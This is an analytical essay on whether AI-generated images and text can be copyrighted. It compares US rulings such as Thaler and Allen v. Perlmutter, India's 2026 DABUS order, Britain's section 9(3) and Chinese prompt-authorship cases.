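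The judges also noted that the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and they inferred that Congress adopted this settled meaning in 1976. They cited a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study computers and copyright. In its 1978 report, the commission called the computer an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do.

That description no longer helps the Copyright Office as much as it seems to. The commission thought a computer contributes nothing creative, so any authorship must come from the people using it. The Office now refuses to treat people who write prompts as authors because it thinks the system makes creative choices. Both views rule out the machine as an author, but the commission's view supports the user's claim to authorship, while the Office's view counts against it.

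The judges rejected Thaler's argument about incentives, as had the judges in his American patent case. They said Congress could respond if the human-only rule ever reduced creative work. They did not decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "authors", requires those authors to be human. If it does, Congress could not extend copyright to works that AI produces autonomously.

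### The argument Thaler made too late

In the district court, Thaler claimed for the first time that he was the author himself, saying he had instructed and directed the machine. Judge Howell held that he had given up this argument by not making it to the Copyright Office. On appeal, he challenged that ruling in one sentence of his opening brief, which the judges held was too little to raise the point. Only India's Registrar of Copyrights has considered the argument for this picture, and he accepted it.

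The American judgment does not hold that anyone who runs an AI system is the author of its output. Judge Millett wrote that the rule requires only a human author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", but she was answering Thaler's complaint that the rule leaves all AI-assisted work unprotected. She called disputes over how much the AI had contributed "neither here nor there" in his case.

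On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. The order was unsigned and came with no explanation or dissent, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI*. The justices did not rule on his claim, although the headline of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* could suggest that they did. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and declining one does not mean it agrees with the lower court. The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands and binds the federal courts in Washington. Appeals courts elsewhere could still disagree, although the Seventh Circuit has already held, in a case about a garden, that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled against a monkey in a case about photographs it took.

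### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

Few people who use AI say, as Thaler did, that they contributed nothing. The Register of Copyrights addressed the ordinary cases in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 comments. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to be its authors.

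The reasoning starts from disputes between people who commission a work and people who carry it out. In one, a nonprofit organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author, and the appeal judges in the case did not think the suggestions were enough to make the nonprofit a joint author. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps. He was the author because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. Authorship depended on how much creative choice the instructions left to the person following them.

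The Office treats prompts like the nonprofit's suggestions. To illustrate, it prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with instructions about weather, lighting and style. The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt had left out, such as the breed, the pose and the expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

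Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times, and some commenters compared this to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Office answered that copyright does not reward effort, and that each new prompt only produces another result left to chance. Choosing the best result does not make the user its author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared such a user to someone who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one. Jackson Pollock, by contrast, did not control where every drop of paint landed, but he chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own movements.

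Two of these arguments are weaker than the others. The same prompt can give different pictures, but this proves little, because some systems let users fix the random starting point and get nearly the same picture again. Fixing it gives them no more control over how the picture looks, and the Office itself says the issue is control, not predictability. The comparison with dice is also too simple. A user who sees that the cat in a picture is too large and asks for a smaller one is responding to the last result, which nobody rolling dice can do.

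The cat experiment tested only one fairly short prompt, much of it about photographic style. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. The Office replied that even a detailed prompt does not control how the system turns it into a picture. This is a claim about how particular products worked in early 2025, and the Office accepted that better tools could change its conclusion. It added that tools that automatically rewrite the user's prompt could strengthen that conclusion.

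Ten months later, the Patent Office took the opposite approach and began treating whatever a model supplies as the product of the inventor's tool. The difference comes partly from what each right protects. A patent covers a solution, which a person can sometimes specify fully in words, whereas copyright covers the particular form of a work, and a picture's form consists largely of details the prompt leaves out.

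### What a person can add

People can still hold copyright in a work that includes AI-generated material, but it covers only what they contributed. The Copyright Office recognises three kinds of contribution.

Copyright can protect a person's own work that remains visible in an AI system's output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from the head and prompted an image generator to make a photorealistic version of the drawing. The Copyright Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves. Kashtanova made no claim to the realistic skin, lighting and shadows. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* suggests that other applicants use this registration as a guide to what to exclude. By contrast, the Office refused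 to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the original photograph was no longer clearly visible.

Arranging material can also count as human authorship. *Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic that combines a human's text with images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In February 2023 the Copyright Office cancelled the comic's original registration and issued a narrower one that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images. Reprinting the comic would infringe the copyright, but printing a single picture from it on a T-shirt probably would not.

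A person can also modify what the system produces. Midjourney lets users mark one area of an image and regenerate only that area, for example to replace a trail through a meadow with a stream. The Office thinks such tools can give users control that prompts do not, because the user decides where each element goes. Whether the changes are creative enough for copyright depends on the case, and choosing and arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough.

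Unlike *Zarya of the Dawn*, *A Single Piece of American Cheese* contained no human text or drawing, but the Office still registered it. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, generated a picture and then replaced one area after another with newly generated material, a technique called inpainting. The Office first refused registration, then granted it at the end of January 2025, solely for his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

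The Office's line is hardest to defend here. It can register an image if the user regenerated dozens of areas, but not if the user only rewrote a prompt hundreds of times, even though a prompt also determined what went into each area. Marking an area forces the system to put the new material there, whereas a prompt for a clock on the left wall may not produce one there. Marking areas therefore gives the user more control, but only over placement. The protection is thin as a result, and others may copy the individual pieces.

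The Office treats AI differently when it merely assists an author. It registered a song in which Randy Travis, a country singer whose speech is severely limited by a stroke, appears to sing. Another singer performed it, and an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings converted the voice to his while keeping the performer's phrasing and timing. The law firm Perkins Coie objects that the Office does not explain why users have more control over a tool that makes an actor look older, or fills the gap left by a deleted object, than over other AI tools. For small repairs, the answer may be that the rest of the work is human. The answer is less clear for a face that a system has largely redrawn.

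Applicants must disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial, and describe what they contributed themselves. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing such material by January 2025, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

### Why the Office advised against a new law

Some commenters wanted Congress to protect AI output anyway, through either copyright or a new, weaker right. Ryan Abbott, who leads Thaler's legal campaign, proposed a presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended no change.

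The Copyright Office saw no need for a new incentive, because AI companies already had patents, copyright in their software, trade secrets and the advantage of being first. It also feared that protection would harm human authors by encouraging a flood of cheap material. Universal Music Group had told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute the royalties of human musicians.

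The point about AI companies does not fully answer the people who wanted protection, because many of them use AI to make works rather than build AI systems. Other commenters had a better reply for those users, arguing that someone whose work costs almost nothing to produce can compete with copyists without a monopoly. That argument holds for a picture made from a single prompt but is weaker for one that took weeks.

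The Office gave three further reasons:

- Disabled creators mostly use AI as a tool, so existing law already protects their work.
- A statute could not draw a much clearer line, because the answer depends on how someone made each work.
- No large gap had yet opened between American law and the law elsewhere, although a Beijing court had already recognised a user as the author of an image he prompted.

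### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen's case tests the Office's view of prompts. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen made it with Midjourney, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. According to his complaint, which BluPrint quotes, he went through 624 iterations and learned when Midjourney followed parts of his instructions and "when it ignored them altogether". His account supports both his claim to skill and the Office's claim that Midjourney determined much of the image.

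Unlike Thaler, Allen named himself as the author. The Office accepted that his edits added creative work of his own and offered to register them. He refused to exclude the image Midjourney generated, so the Office registered nothing. He sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and later hired the lawyer who represented Thaler, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises Allen's main argument as a claim that the Office applies a double standard. Photographers get copyright even when the camera surprises them or chance plays a part, yet the Office expects AI users to control the details of the result. He relies on an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, although the defendant said that a machine had produced it. The decision gives him less support than it first appears to,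 because the justices relied on what the photographer had done before the exposure, including posing Wilde, choosing the costume and arranging the draperies, whereas Allen described a scene and Midjourney composed it. Still, photographers often accept details they neither planned nor noticed, and the Office has not said how much of a picture a person must determine.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, argues that Allen provided ideas and picked a favourite from the results. It also asks Judge William Martínez to defer to the Office. Judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. But the government says that deciding whether Allen controlled the image requires applying settled law to the facts, and that the judge should therefore overturn the Office's refusal only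 if it was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects the ruling to be the first in which a court directly addresses how much creative direction is enough. The ruling may be narrower than that. If Martínez accepts the government's approach, he could find the refusal reasonable on this record without saying whether he would have reached the same conclusion or what more detailed prompts might achieve. A ruling for Allen would have to be broader, explaining why the prompts, alone or together with the edits, made Allen the author of the whole picture.

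Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as undecided on 7 July, and no ruling appears to have been issued since. The losing side can appeal to the Tenth Circuit, whose decision would carry more weight because a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

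## India and Britain: the person behind the computer as author

The American courts refused copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* because it had no human author. India's Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, could treat Thaler as the work's author in his order of 31 August 2026 because India's Copyright Act names an author for computer-generated works. Britain's Act has had the same attribution rule since 1988. Neither provision is secure, because Thaler has appealed against the Indian decision and the British government wants to repeal its provision.

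### How the picture reached the Registrar

Thaler applied in 2022, naming DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. In July 2023 the Copyright Office told him to name an author whom the law recognises. His reply did not satisfy officials, who arranged a hearing for March 2024. His lawyer asked to move it by ten days, but the office set no new date for two years, and Thaler eventually petitioned the Delhi High Court. The office gave him a new date one day before a judge considered the petition. In an order of 9 April 2026 in *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr*, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela asked the Registrar to finish the hearing within eight weeks if possible.

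Pandit thought the questions mattered beyond this one picture, so he appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, to advise him independently. He also pressed Thaler on whether DABUS had come into existence on its own, designed its own architecture, written its own source code and chosen its own training method, which most courts had avoided asking by accepting Thaler's account of the system. The Indian Copyright Office's order treats it as admitted that DABUS had not designed its architecture, chosen its training method or supplied the material for the picture, and this did much to settle who the author was.

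### Why the picture counts as original

Indian copyright covers only "original" works, but the Act does not define the word. The Copyright Office had objected that a neural network merely completes statistical patterns, whereas originality requires human intellectual effort. It relied on *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), in which India's Supreme Court held that a work needs a minimal degree of creativity and that labour and money alone are not enough.

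Pandit decided this point in Thaler's favour. He read *Modak* as requiring only that a work be neither a copy nor merely commonplace or mechanical. Nobody had shown that the picture reproduced an earlier one. Its arrangement of colours, forms and spaces did not follow inevitably from anything in the training material, and Thaler had not supplied it in finished form. Pandit thought the objection about statistical patterns concerned how the picture was made, not whether it was copied or commonplace.

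He still had to address the fact that no person had directly made the final image. He held that a computer-generated work can be original even if a person did not choose every element. Someone must select and supply the material, then configure and start a process that is more than trivial, and the result must be an independent and expressive work. Hariharan had given the best reason for reading the Act this way, which is that Parliament created a category for computer-generated works, and it would be nearly empty if each of them failed because nobody had chosen its final form.

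Pandit limited his conclusion to the evidence in these proceedings, and *Modak* and the other decisions he cited were not about AI. *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, a commentary by the Indian intellectual property firm Intepat, points out that he had no evidence of copying, which does not establish that there was none. A court with more evidence could decide otherwise.

### The person who causes a work to be created

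Section 2(d) of the Indian Act names an author for each kind of work. For a musical work it is the composer, for a photograph the person who takes it, and for a film the producer. For a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, it is "the person who causes the work to be created".

Thaler argued that this phrase calls for an inquiry into causes. In his view, he was the upstream cause because he had built and trained the system, but DABUS was the immediate cause, and therefore the author, because it had produced the final form. Pandit answered that the Act does not distinguish between upstream and immediate causes and assigns authorship to a person regardless of what performed the last step. Relying on dictionary definitions, he read "causes" to mean being responsible for bringing the work into existence. DABUS worked without supervision once Thaler had started it, but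 "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work".

Pandit limited the rule by requiring a sufficient connection with the particular work, so owning or developing the system is not enough by itself. He found that connection in Thaler's own account of conceiving and configuring the system, supplying the photographs, text and descriptions for training, and starting the process that produced the picture. Nobody else had done any of these things. Pandit considered them together and did not say whether any one of them would have been enough.

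Thaler's connection with this particular picture is weaker than it looks, because the photographs, text and configuration would link him just as closely to any other picture that DABUS made from the same material. Only starting the process was specific to this picture, and DABUS then ran without a prompt. Pandit's limit clearly excludes a company that merely sells an image generator. How much someone who both builds and runs a system must do to satisfy it is less clear.

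Thaler also relied on an Indian minister's statement to the upper house of Parliament in February 2024 that existing law could protect AI-generated works and needed no new category of rights. Pandit agreed that the law could protect them, but said it could do so only because it already names a person as their author. The statement shows that the Indian government, at least in 2024, was content with a rule like the one the British government now wants to remove.

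### Whether originality and authorship have come apart

Pandit took some of his language from American decisions, including the idea that an author is the "mastermind" behind a work. One of these decisions was the 1884 Supreme Court ruling on a photograph of Oscar Wilde, which Jason Allen also cites in his dispute with the US Copyright Office. Another was *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* was not one of its authors, despite his substantial contributions.

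In *Originality Without Authorship*, a post on the Indian blog SpicyIP, the law students Nanda and Subramanian object that he treated the person who starts a process as its mastermind. They are right that the American decisions look for control over the expression, and Thaler insisted that he had not determined what the picture would look like. The US Copyright Office relies on the same idea of control to deny authorship to people who write detailed prompts, and Thaler had not written a prompt at all.

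Pandit's reasoning is stronger where it relies on the Indian Act, because a person can cause something without controlling its details. He said that the American cases were only aids and that his decision rested on the Indian wording. But when he later restated the test, he asked who had exercised "such creative control" and made "such proximate and material arrangements" that the work could fairly count as caused by that person. Thaler's claim to authorship looks weak if creative control is required. Otherwise, the test may require little more than setting up a process and starting it.

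The picture's originality raises a deeper difficulty. Pandit quoted a 1916 English judgment under which an original work is one that originates from its author. He found that Thaler is the author, but that the arrangement of shapes and colours that makes the picture original emerged from processes inside DABUS, so its originality does not come from its author. Nanda and Subramanian welcome the decision to treat originality, authorship and ownership as separate questions, which they think the American courts merged. But they ask whether *Modak*, with its references to discernment and choice, can describe a computation at all.

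Pandit could reply that the legal author is often someone who did not supply the creativity. In India, a film producer is an author even if other people wrote, directed and shot the film. That answers the question of authorship but not of originality, because people still make the creative choices in a film. On originality, Pandit argues that the inquiry should cover the whole process, including the material Thaler chose and how he configured the system.

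That answer makes the decision hard to extend to ordinary users of AI. Someone who types one line into a commercial image generator starts the process but chooses no training material and configures very little. The company that trained the model did most of the preparation, but it has no connection with the particular picture. A registrar might regard the user as the person who caused the picture, or decide that nobody did enough. Pandit expressly declined to rule on other kinds of AI-assisted creation. Intepat is right that the decision lays down no general rule in favour of developers, owners or operators.

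### A refusal that Thaler could have avoided

At the last hearing, on 24 June 2026, Pandit offered to let Thaler name himself as the author. Thaler declined. As in his patent cases, he did not want credit for a machine's work, and he argued that naming him would mislead the public about how the picture was made. He would accept the entry only if the register also recorded DABUS as the generator. Pandit considered this a conditional offer, not a correction of the form, and Pandit had no power to rewrite the application himself.

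The two main entries on the form now contradicted each other. The author is normally the first owner, so Thaler had to explain how he could own a picture by DABUS. He said that no transfer was necessary, because he owned and controlled DABUS and his arrangements had produced the work. He also cited an exception that makes the person who commissions certain works their first owner. Pandit found that no exception applied and that owning a machine does not give anyone copyright in its output. Thaler had also conceded that DABUS could not have transferred anything to him.

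Pandit also gave a practical reason. People who want to reproduce a picture use the register to find out who can give them permission. If it names a machine as the author and a man as the owner, with no legal link between them, they cannot tell whether his permission is valid.

The application therefore failed because of what Thaler had entered on the form. On Pandit's findings, Thaler probably already holds an unregistered Indian copyright in the picture, and he can apply again as the author. He can also ask separately for a neutral remark that DABUS generated the picture, although Pandit did not promise to allow it. Nanda and Subramanian think such remarks would be useful, and they cite the American requirement that applicants disclose AI-generated material. Pandit's concern for people who consult the register supports their view, but he thought a general disclosure policy might need new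 forms and should not be decided in a single application.

Thaler appealed instead of applying again. On 26 November 2026 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court issued notice, asking the other side to respond, and listed the next hearing for March 2027, as Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. Issuing notice implies no view on who should win. The appeal concerns whether DABUS can be the author. Thaler has no reason to challenge the finding that the picture is original, and the Registrar is defending his own decision, so the judge may hear no argument that the picture is unoriginal.

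### Section 9(3) and the missing human author

In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author when a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is computer-generated. The Act defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (18 March 2026).

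Lord Young, then trade and industry secretary, told Parliament that the British bill would be the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with AI, and that it should give people the confidence to invest in it. Ministers also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were programs that applied specialists' rules. These were valuable, but it was not clear that copyright covered them.

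Section 9(3) is only one way British law can protect what people make with AI. If a photographer edits her own picture with an AI tool, she has ordinary copyright in it, because the creative expression is hers. Sound recordings, films and broadcasts have separate protection that rewards the producer's investment and does not depend on creativity, so recordings of birdsong and of AI-generated songs both qualify. Section 9(3) matters mainly for text and images to which no human made a creative contribution.

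Section 9(3) covers only original works, and a work that by definition has no human author seems unable to pass the originality test. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it expresses the author's creative choices and shows a "personal touch". The conflict arose after the section was enacted, when this test came into British law from the European Union. The English judgment of 1916 that Pandit quoted had asked only whether the work was a copy and whether it originated from its author.

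Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes two readings of section 9(3). In the first, the section only identifies the author, so the work must still pass the originality test, which a computer's output cannot do. In the second, Parliament deliberately made an exception to the test. Fairhurst thinks the government favours the second reading, but the government's own position is more guarded. It expects a court to give the section some effect, because Parliament plainly meant it to have one, but does not know how a court would define an original work that a machine made alone.

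The reading that leaves section 9(3) with nothing to cover is hard to accept, since it would mean that Parliament wrote a definition, a rule of authorship and a special 50-year term for works that cannot exist. British judges could avoid this reading by following Pandit's approach, looking for originality in the result and using section 9(3) only to decide who the author is. But they would have to loosen the British test, which ties originality to an author's personality, whereas the test in *Modak* requires only minimal creativity.

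### The two definitions side by side

The Indian and British provisions resemble each other closely enough that people often describe them as the same rule. The wording differs in ways that could change who the author is:

| | India, section 2(d)(vi) | Britain, section 9(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | "the person who causes the work to be created" | "person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken" |
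| Works covered | Literary, dramatic, musical or artistic works that are "computer-generated" | The same kinds of work, but only if there is no human author |
| Term | No special term in the clause | 50 years from creation |
| Rulings | The Registrar's order of August 2026, now under appeal | Largely untested in court |

"Causes" points to the person responsible for the result, while "arrangements" suggests organisation, such as providing equipment, material and money. Suppose a magazine editor pays for an image generator and lists the subjects, and a freelancer writes the prompts and picks the pictures. The editor has a fair claim to have made the necessary arrangements, but the freelancer comes closer to having caused each picture.

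A British judge might still choose the freelancer. The UK government believes that the author of a work made with a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who entered the prompt. The statute does not specify this, and its word "necessary" does not help, because the picture could not exist without the model's developer either. Pandit's test also refers to "arrangements" but requires them to be "proximate and material", and the word "proximate" excludes distant contributors. If Indian courts adopt this test, the two countries' rules may produce similar results in practice.

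Britain's section 9(3) applies only when a work has no human author, so ordinary copyright applies instead when an artist shapes an AI picture enough to be its author in the usual sense. The Indian clause has no such condition, so Pandit could call Thaler the mastermind of the picture and still apply the clause to it. A British judge who accepted that description would have to ask whether the picture had a human author, which would rule out section 9(3).

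The British government says that most countries, including the United States and China, have no specific protection for these works, and that a small number, including India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore, have something similar to the British section. Slaughter and May's *UK Government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* also places Britain among the few countries with such protection. Some law-firm commentary makes the section sound rarer than it is. RPC's June 2026 summary, *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, calls it a "unique UK right", and Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* says no other country's copyright law contains such a provision. India's clause disproves both statements.

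The government's list omits Ireland. McLoughlin, Bourke and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe an Irish rule worded almost the same as the British one, which the Irish courts have not yet considered. The conflict in British law is more acute in Ireland, because Ireland belongs to the European Union and must apply the Union's originality test directly. New Zealand took its rule from the 1988 Act, including the 50-year term, as AJ Park's *Copyright in works created by AI* explains. If an employee starts the process as part of her job, she is the author and her employer is the owner. The *Fact sheet* from Copyright Licensing New Zealand, the body that licenses copying there, also names the user, meaning the person who entered the parameters, as the default owner.

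The British wording has spread further than the Indian, but India has worked out in more detail what its wording means. The government wrote in March that the foreign provisions were largely untested. That has been less true of India since August, although a registrar rather than a judge tested the clause.

### Why the British government prefers repeal

The British government asked about computer-generated works in a wider consultation on AI and copyright, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. The options were to keep the protection, clarify it or remove it. Ministers said in advance that they would remove it unless they received enough evidence that it did some good.

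Fewer than half of the respondents answered this part. Of those who answered it in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. On a separate question, 87% of those who answered thought the law would benefit from clarification. These figures show the opinion of the people who chose to reply, many of whom worked in the creative industries, and many used template letters. But few AI companies defended the protection in any detail. OpenAI told the government that removing the protection would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in what its models generate.

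However, 41% of those who answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation expected a negative effect. Only 34% answered it, so this is about one in seven of the people surveyed. In written answers, the most common complaint was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some respondents suggested a shorter term, generally between two and ten years, or a right like the one in sound recordings, which would protect the particular output without requiring originality. Such a right would remove the conflict in section 9(3) and keep some protection.

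The government gave several reasons for preferring removal:

- Copyright exists to encourage and reward human creativity.
- Making these works was difficult and costly in the 1980s. It is now cheap, so people probably need no special incentive.
- Other rights, such as the database right that Britain adopted in the 1990s, now protect much of the weather and statistical data that ministers had in mind in 1988.
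- The United States and China attract more investment in AI without a rule like section 9(3).
- The consultation produced very little evidence that anyone uses the protection or that it has much economic effect.

The argument about cost is the strongest, at least for pictures and text that take a few seconds to generate. The comparison with the United States and China is weaker, because investment in AI depends on many other things and the government itself reports that Chinese courts have sometimes protected AI-generated pictures under ordinary copyright. The lack of evidence that section 9(3) is used is also a weaker argument than it looks, because copyright in Britain arises automatically and an owner has no reason to invoke the section until someone copies the work and disputes the claim.

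Removing section 9(3) would affect fewer works than one might expect from the figures. Human work made with AI assistance would keep ordinary copyright, and AI-generated music and video would keep the protection for recordings and films, but wholly AI-generated text and images would lose their protection. British courts would then have to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI picture to count as its author, a question the US Copyright Office has been trying to answer. The question is less urgent at present because someone who contributes too little for ordinary authorship may still qualify under section 9(3) as the person who made the arrangements.

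The government has set no date for removing the protection. It proposed to keep monitoring how people use it, and to remove it if no evidence of its value emerges. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* interprets this as ministers postponing a likely removal. In *Wednesday 18th March 2026*, her written statement to Parliament as technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026) did not include section 9(3) among the four areas for the next stage of work. Those areas are digital replicas of people's voices and faces, labels on AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creators.

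Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee on digital, culture, media and sport, asked the government in a letter of 13 October which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). None of her five other questions, which covered matters such as the delayed consultation on digital replicas and the taskforce on labels, concerned computer-generated works. Section 9(3) therefore stays in force, and nobody in government or on the committee is pressing for a decision on it.

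## China and the European Union: when prompting makes the user an author

Under British and Indian law, someone can be the author of a picture because they arranged for a computer to make it. Chinese and German law have no such rule, so someone who prompts a picture there has copyright only if the prompting makes them an author in the ordinary sense. A Beijing court accepted in 2023 that prompting can do this. In 2026 a Munich court agreed in principle but refused protection to all three logos in the case.

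### *Li v. Liu*

In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make a photorealistic picture of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social platform Xiaohongshu and tagged it as an AI illustration. A few days later a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without the platform's watermark. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan. The judgment, the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), sets out how he made the picture, which he demonstrated by repeating the process on video:

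1. He loaded two models that other users had shared online, one for realistic portraits and a smaller add-on.
2. He wrote a prompt describing the type of picture, the woman's face and braids, the evening light and the look of old camera film.
3. He entered a negative prompt, which lists things the system should leave out.
4. He set the numerical parameters. These included the picture's height, how closely the system should follow the prompt, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point.
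5. He then made three changes, looking at a new picture each time. He adjusted the weight of the add-on model, lowered the seed by one, and added words about the woman's manner and pose. The fourth picture was the one he posted.

Lin (2025), in a critique of the judgment, counts 20 terms in the first prompt and 120 in the negative prompt. Li wrote only the first of those 120 himself and copied the rest from a forum.

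China's Copyright Law requires a work to be an intellectual achievement and to be original. The judges found the intellectual achievement in the whole process, from Li's first idea to his final choice. He had decided how to present the woman, selected and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and judged which picture matched what he wanted. For the picture to be original, Li had to have made it independently and expressed something personal in it. The judges conceded that the model had drawn essentially all the lines and colours, but they found that Li had designed the elements through his prompts and the layout through his parameters, and that his successive adjustments showed his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment".

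At the hearing, Li changed individual prompts and parameters and got different pictures. The judges took this as a sign that the result was not mechanical, meaning that different people would not all get the same picture. That is weak evidence of creativity, because changing the seed also produces a different picture, in ways the user can't predict. The words Li added about pose are better evidence, since he could at least intend a particular effect when he added them.

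The judges also addressed the objection that a client who describes a painting to an artist does not become its author. They said a human artist has a will of his own and puts his judgment into the painting, whereas a generative model has no free will and is not a legal subject. They reasoned that the user therefore has no rival for authorship and is simply using a tool. The US Copyright Office uses the same comparison to reach the opposite result. Its reasoning is more convincing on this point, because the absence of a rival author does not make the client an author, and the human-only rule allows for pictures that have no author.

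The judges' comparison with photography is stronger. A smartphone automates far more of the process than an early camera did, and Chinese law still protects a photograph if it reflects the photographer's original input. They also argued, as a matter of policy, that copyright exists to encourage creation and should therefore encourage people to create with the newest tools.

The model could not be the author because the Copyright Law recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. Its developers were eligible, but they had put their intellectual effort into the tool. They had not intended to make this picture, decided what it would show or taken part in making it. The licence for Stable Diffusion also disclaimed any rights in what users generate.

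Li therefore owned the copyright, and Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about $70. The judges added that someone in Li's position must disclose the use of AI, both as a matter of good faith and to protect the public's right to know. Li had done so with his tag.

### How later Chinese courts asked for proof

Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed the same approach. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the claimants in both cases won because they had repeatedly designed and revised their prompts, adjusted parameters and chosen among the results for stated reasons. The Changshu case concerned a picture of half a heart, and Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) counts the court as the second in China to protect an AI-generated image.

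The designer Feng Runjuan lost a similar case in Zhangjiagang, in the same province as Changshu. She had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs and posted them with her prompt. *Copyright Litigation in China* (Hugh Stephens Blog) translates the prompt, a single line asking for a jelly texture, a cute pink butterfly shape, a glass texture and a light background. A manufacturer approached her about a licence, then made the chairs without one. The court held on 19 March 2025 that copyright covers output when a person uses AI as a tool and contributes original intellectual input, but not when the system mainly generates the output by itself. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the court found Feng's pictures were mainly generated by the system, and that she lost her appeal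 to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court.

Feng's problem was partly one of evidence. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm LeanWill writing in *Intellectual Property 2026*, claimants now need records of how they generated a picture, and it counts against them if the same prompts no longer produce the same picture. Repeatability is a poor test of authorship because it helps to show who made a picture and how, but not whether the maker was creative. The claimant Li could repeat his picture because he ran Stable Diffusion on his own computer with a known seed. Someone using a commercial service may be unable to do so, particularly after the company updates its model, however much thought went into the picture.

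In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced that a higher court had upheld its refusal to protect a picture of a cat pendant. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, claimants must explain the thinking behind the picture, the commands they entered and how they selected and changed the results, and submit evidence for all of it. The claimant in the pendant case had no complete generation records. In *Li v. Liu* in 2023, the same court had accepted a video that Li made afterwards, and had treated him as the picture's maker "in the absence of contrary evidence".

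For a user who may one day have to sue in China, these rulings suggest keeping:

- every prompt, including the rejected ones, with its date;
- the model version, parameters and seed, where the service reveals them;
- the intermediate pictures, not only the final one;
- a note of why each change was made, written at the time;
- any sketches, and any edits made in other software.

Copyright in the prompts is a separate question. A company had published six sets of Midjourney prompts for pictures in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, laid out like pages from a biological encyclopedia. Someone else entered identical prompts, and near-identical pictures appeared on the defendants' Xiaohongshu account. The company argued that its prompts were literary works, much like screenplays, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). In November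 2025 the court rejected this argument and treated the prompts, which were unstructured lists, as mere ideas. It suggested that a more elaborate and specific set might qualify for copyright, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026).

This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, because Li's prompt was also a list of keywords. If such a list contains only ideas, it is unclear how it put Li's personal expression into the picture. One answer is that the Beijing judges also relied on Li's adjustments and final choice, but three changes, one of them to the seed, are weak support.

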